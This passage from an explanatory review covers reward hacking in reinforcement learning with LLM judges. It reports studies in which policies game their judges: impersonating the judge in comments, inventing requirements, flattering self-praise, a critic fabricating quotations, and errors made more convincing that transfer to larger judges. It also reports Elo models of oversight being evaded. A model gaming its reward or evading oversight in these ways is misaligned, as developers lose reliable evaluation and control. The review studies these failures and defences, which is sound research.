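The policy learned its strategy from a judge with 4 billion parameters, but the strategy also worked on a gold judge about 30 times that size. A comparison of the judges suggests one reason. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

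| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 85.1 | fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | rose |
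| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning and scores | 89.3 | rose |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but the gold reward rose only with the one that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for an effective judge. Another possible explanation is that a judge trained to copy another judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so an exploit that works on the copy is likely to work on the original. Judges trained on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, agreed with it less and led to lower gold rewards.

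The exploit also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training these judges, so copying can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares two answers to the same prompt. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the benchmark's reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On harder prompts, such as software and mathematics questions, it scored only 39%. Another Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts by inventing requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's.

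This transfer has limits. The policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that a large judge from another company would not have.

### What transfer means for relying on a stronger judge

Developers may want to train with a small, cheap judge and use a large one to check the result. If the small judge learned from the large one, this check is not independent, and the large judge can miss the same errors that the model learned to exploit in the small one.

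Transfer also weakens the argument that a policy can't find exploits in a much more capable judge. A policy trained directly against a very strong judge doesn't have the series of weaker opponents that the Go adversaries had, but a smaller imitation of the judge can replace them. The Llama policy fooled a model about 15 times its size without ever receiving a reward from it.

This result suggests that the rubric study might have ended differently with a longer run. As far as the panel could tell, GPT-OSS-120B was not exploited there, but that run lasted only about 475 steps, and the policies trained with reasoning judges did not make their rapid gains until after step 700. The step counts are only roughly comparable, though, because the batch sizes and tasks differed. A verifier that has to check specific criteria may also be harder to fool than a judge that gives one overall score, and a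 panel drawn from three companies is less likely to share a single blind spot.

### One judge with four different biases

If a judge's remaining flaws matter more than its average strength, it helps to know which flaws a policy finds first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL for this purpose. (This is a different Wang from the one who ran the GSM8K experiments.) They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters and used a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-27B, in two roles. In one, it scored answers against a rubric. In the other, it looked for a single planted feature:

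reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the feature

The rubric score alone served as the gold reward. Because the judge model stayed the same, any difference between runs on the same task had to come from the planted bias or chance. The biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, a fixed structure, or self-praise in the answer. The researchers tested each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench.

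They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. Onsets ranged from step 68 to 478, and two of the eight runs showed no hacking.

| Planted bias | VerInstruct: odds ratio | VerInstruct: onset | HealthBench: odds ratio | HealthBench: onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 | 0.91 | step 91 |
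| Warm tone | – | none | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Fixed structure | 0.86 | step 301 | – | none |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 0.57 | step 460 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good answer had the feature, divided by the odds that a bad answer had it. For example, if 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.17 ÷ 0.83), or about 0.54.

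On each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with the good work, even before the bonus has much effect. A feature that tends to appear in bad answers loses reward on the rubric, which works against the bonus. They suspect that the two runs without hacking showed none because the policy rarely wrote the feature on those tasks, and that hacking might have appeared in a longer run. This explanation would fit the exposure experiments.

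The policy's skill affected how fast a feature spread after the onset. For most biases, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the fixed structure spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it managed the structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The structure spread at nearly the same speed whatever the size of the bonus. At every size tested, the share of answers using the structure took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%. This supports a limited version of the premise that a weak policy lacks the skill to exploit some flaws, though here the lack of skill only slowed the exploitation.

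The pattern in the odds ratios is based on six runs, all with the same small policy. The planted bonus was also more reliable than most real biases, since it applied almost every time the feature appeared.

The bias that the policy took longest to exploit did the most damage. Without a planted bias in the judge, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with the bias toward particular words and 43.2 with the bias toward a warm tone. With the self-praise bias, it fell to 36.1. A developer who tested this judge with a 300-step run on HealthBench would have found the two milder biases but missed the self-praise bias.

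## How the gap shrinks as policies improve

Training is supposed to make a policy more capable, and each improvement reduces the judge's lead. Within a run, the policy gets better at the task while the frozen judge stays the same. Across model generations, each new flagship model may be more capable than any model that could judge it.

Smaller models don't have the second problem. A developer can train a small model with its largest model as the judge, and the small model is unlikely to catch up with the judge during the run. Claim B could therefore hold for that run even if it can't apply to the flagship.

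The lead hardly changed in Wang's GSM8K runs because no combination of policy and judge raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. A Google DeepMind study shows what happens when a policy does improve.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The policy was a model of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash class. When asked to solve the held-out problems itself, the judge got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below this level and passed it after a small amount of training.

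The researchers used an answer key, which played no part in the reward, to track the policy's accuracy and the judge's reliability. They measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge accepts 65 of those and 5 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.76. If it later accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, it still gives the right verdict 74% of the time, but the MCC drops to 0.29.

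When the policy trained on the judge's scores alone, its reward kept rising. Its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the MCC declined steadily. At its peak, the policy was about six points better at the task than the judge. Training on a judge's scores can make a policy better than the judge, probably because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. So if training goes well, a judge's small lead over the policy will disappear.

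The policy learned crude exploits, such as adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, but its effective strength fell because it checked less and less of the work.

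The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. We would expect this if the gap matters, but a weaker judge is also worse regardless of the policy, so the result could reflect the judge's quality alone. Wang's paired comparisons tried to resolve this ambiguity.

Two simple remedies backfired. Showing the judge two solutions at a time sped up hacking, because the judge chose between them partly on grounds other than correctness. Making the policy write its solution in numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell rapidly.

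### Adding a critic that improves with the policy

Debate was the remedy that worked. After the policy writes a solution, a critic writes a short argument against it, and the judge reads both. If the judge gives the solution a reward of r, the critic gets 1 − r. The same model plays both roles under different instructions, so the critic becomes more capable as the policy does. Kenton and colleagues think this makes debate more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve.

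| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the answer key. Kenton and colleagues considered what happened after the peak more important. With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

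Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. But training the critic also seems to matter, since early experiments with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early experiments with no limit on length, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, including those over correct solutions. The policy's accuracy collapsed. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward still came from getting them rejected.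 Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

When the policy could rebut the critique, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critique alone. But the judge still limits what debate can achieve. A critic trained on true labels learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, while a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict made only slow progress.

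### A model that judges its own work

When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the policy have the same weights, so the judge has no advantage in size or training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this setup on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each question and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou trained the model on these verdicts with DPO, the method used in the creative-writing experiments, in two rounds of 128 questions each, and ran the experiment three times.

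The model had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, so it was right only about 21% of the time. After training, it accepted 94% of its own answers to the test questions, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, it might have just become a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this with a frozen copy of the original model. The share of wrong answers that the copy accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so the errors themselves had become more convincing. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy did not widen.

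There is a limit to how far a judge's acceptance rate can exceed the truth:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

The right-hand side can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because FPR is at most 1. At 20% accuracy, the difference can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, so the difference could be at most 16 points, and the measured difference was 9. A policy that improves on a fixed set of problems therefore has fewer wrong answers to disguise. But developers tend to move on to harder problems, where the policy makes new errors.

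The convincing errors also worked on larger judges that weren't used in training. Qwen3-14B, which is 3.5 times the size of the policy, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. A panel of judges from three model families accepted an answer only if all of them did, and its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 44% to 55%. These judges were poor from the start, so the result is weak evidence about an excellent judge. But as with the Llama policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b, training against a small judge produced exploits that worked on a bigger one.

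Zhou found a much more effective defence in making the judge commit to its own answer first, which Wang had suggested but not tried. An instruction to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain left the judge accepting 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down an answer of its own before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. If the judge's answer is truly independent and it accepts only an exact match, then

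FPR ≤ 1 − share of such problems that the judge solves

The judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. It solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. The 72% rate under the earlier instruction was far above this, which suggests that seeing the policy's answer had influenced the judge's calculation.

Zhou then trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across the three runs. This supports Claim B more than it first appears to, because the judge was much more accurate than the policy despite having the same weights. It solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 21%, presumably because only the judge had room to reason. The runs were very short, though, and the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

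Having the judge commit to its own solution first becomes a less useful defence as the policy catches up. When a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did this before choosing the best of 16 programs, its choices became slightly more misleading, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The same step improved the choices of an 8-billion-parameter judge. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own also rejects correct answers to problems it gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues' policy got six points ahead of its judge under ordinary judging, and this rule would have rewarded little of that progress. The rule also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which an essay doesn't have.

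### When an older model judges a newer one

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current systems to grade the next generation. People would then write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the method, but would not grade the outputs themselves. This is a forecast and does not describe how Google DeepMind trains its released models.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges evaluate solutions from newer, stronger models. The researchers divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%. In each test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model and had to choose the better one. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three training methods.

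All nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions did worse on the stronger group's. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, and neither a larger judge nor any one training method consistently reduced it. This fits Wang's observation that the larger policy's mistakes were harder for the same judge to spot. Judges trained on the stronger group's solutions were less affected by the reverse change. On the weaker group's solutions, they scored within about three points of judges trained on that group, and sometimes scored higher.

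New questions often hurt judges more than new models did. Most judges lost between 2 and 10 points on questions they had not seen in training. A developer who gives harder problems to a more capable policy changes both the questions and the solutions, and the two losses might add up.

These losses are modest, but no training process had selected the mistakes of the models in this study for being convincing. The results therefore show how much accuracy a judge may lose before optimization against it begins. The judges were also fine-tuned on a fixed set of solutions, so a general-purpose model prompted to judge may lose less accuracy.

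### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating for that game, and

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

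An overseer rated 1,300 against an opponent rated 1,700 wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9% of the time. If the ratings are swapped, it wins about 91% of the time.

A player's rating in the game depends on its general capability g, but only within a certain range:

- below a threshold g₁, the rating stays at a minimum, because the player isn't capable enough to play properly;
- between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises in a straight line;
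- above g₂, the rating stays at a maximum, because the player has nothing left to learn.

Skill at noughts and crosses has a low maximum, since two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues found a similar limit in a simple counting game, which language models played by writing programs. Extra capability stopped helping once a model had found the best strategy.

The formula from Engels and colleagues' study of weak overseers implies that some risk remains even when the overseer is stronger. They set that case aside because they reasoned that a trusted, stronger overseer removes the problem. An overseer with an 800-point lead in the game loses about 1% of contests, and each further 400 points makes losses about ten times rarer. If all 9,600 solutions in one of Wang's 150-step runs were attempts to fool a judge with an 800-point lead, about 95 would succeed, and training would reinforce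 them. With a 1,200-point lead, about 10 would succeed.

The maximum rating also limits what a stronger judge can achieve. If the judge has reached its maximum in the game, 500 points above the policy, it loses about 5% of contests, and an even more capable judge would lose just as often. The minimum rating matters for easy exploits such as "Thought process:", because making the policy less capable won't lower its rating in a game where those exploits work.

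The formula also assumes that ratings stay fixed. Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's rating at fooling one judge without making it more capable in general. The Go adversaries, for example, beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. A policy can therefore close the gap that matters for exploitation while remaining far less capable than the judge overall.

The experiments covered four games, with models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points. More capable overseers usually did better, but how much capability helped each side varied. In a game about hiding a malicious function in a program, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. More capable attackers were more likely to write a malicious function that worked, but they didn't hide it any better.

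Engels and colleagues also analyse a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, much as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation to grade the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of capability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If equally capable players have equal ratings, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. If the overseer's rating is 400 points higher at equal capability, it succeeds 50% of the time in one step and 58% in two. So a chain of judges helps only if judging is easier than deceiving at equal capability, and even then the improvement in this example is small.

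### Sudden onsets

Exploitation may jump suddenly as policies improve, though the Elo curves and OpenAI's scaling laws both assume that it grows smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that found phase transitions in some of the reinforcement learning environments it examined, meaning points at which slightly more capable agents abruptly start to exploit a flawed reward. If language models treat judges in the same way, a developer could test a judge on a series of small policies and see no warning before a larger one exploited it.

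The newer evidence from language models doesn't show a clear threshold. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes, the difference between acceptance rate and accuracy ended up at 53 to 64 points for every size. Every model exploited its own judgments, so any threshold must lie below the smallest one.

Chance differences between runs can also look like a capability threshold. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. It did not rise in the other two. A researcher who ran two models once each might see exploitation in only the larger one and wrongly attribute the difference to capability. Abrupt changes within a single run, such as Su's, are better documented, and they happen while the policy's size stays the same.

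### Replacing the judge as the policy improves

The obvious reply to a shrinking gap is to stop using a frozen judge. Developers can train the policy for a while, collect new judgments of its current outputs, train a new judge on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate how much this helps. For one judge and a policy at distance d from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), the law is

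gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

Now divide the distance into k equal rounds, each with a new judge. Each round covers d ÷ k and adds

(d ÷ k) × (a − b × ln(d ÷ k))

Since ln(d ÷ k) = ln d − ln k, the k rounds together give

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d) + b × d × ln k

so replacing the judge adds b × d × ln k. This table uses made-up coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.4, and a total distance of 10.

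| Rounds | Distance covered with each judge | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 |

With one judge, the gold reward would have peaked at a distance of about 4.5, and most of the run would have lowered it. With four judges, no round reaches that distance. The gain is proportional to b, the coefficient that larger judges reduce, so replacing judges helps most when they are weak. It does not reduce the random noise that Gao and colleagues associate with a.

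The estimate assumes that distances add up from one round to the next and that a and b stay the same. It can't hold for very short rounds, because it predicts unlimited gains as the number of rounds grows. The more important assumption here is that b stays the same, which requires each new judge to be as reliable on the improved policy's work as the first judge was on the original policy's. In OpenAI's set-up, a fixed gold model could always supply the labels. A developer whose policy has become more capable than every available judge has no such source, and people may struggle to label the work too.

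Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the idea over four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges were smaller reward models, while a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and the gold reward. The judges became more robust with each round, and the gold reward rose. But for most methods the improvement faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method. The formula would instead predict an equal gain every round if each round started where the last one ended and covered the same distance.

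Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that carried over their earlier training often failed to recover from exploits they had learned in an early round, even when trained against a new judge.

Retraining also helps judges keep up with newer models. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, judges trained on the stronger group's solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on that group than judges trained on the weaker group's. Updating an existing judge with the newer solutions recovered much of this gain, and in two of three cases nearly all of it. However, the correct verdicts came from an answer key, so the researchers didn't have to find another reliable source of labels.

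*HarnessRL* (2026) describes a system that revises the rubric, rather than the judge, during training. One model call proposes a change, and another tests it on the current policy before accepting it. A change meant to remove a criterion that rewards something irrelevant must lower the scores of answers the policy has already written. A rise in scores would not show that the change worked, because the new rubric might be easier to exploit.

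Replacing the judge also has drawbacks. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, keeps its judge frozen because a changing reward can destabilize training and make it harder to tell which behaviour earned a score. Frozen judges also make experiments easier to interpret, which may be one reason so much of the evidence on Claim B comes from them.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that updating the judge along with the policy reduces the harm from outdated judgments. It also reports that models relying only on rewards they generate themselves, without human preference data, often fail to become reliable judges. It warns mainly that the policy and the judge may settle on better-hidden exploits. If each new judge learns only from the exploits that developers have found, training will favour the ones they have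 missed. A fall in the number of detected exploits could therefore mean either that the policy has improved or that its exploits have become harder to detect.
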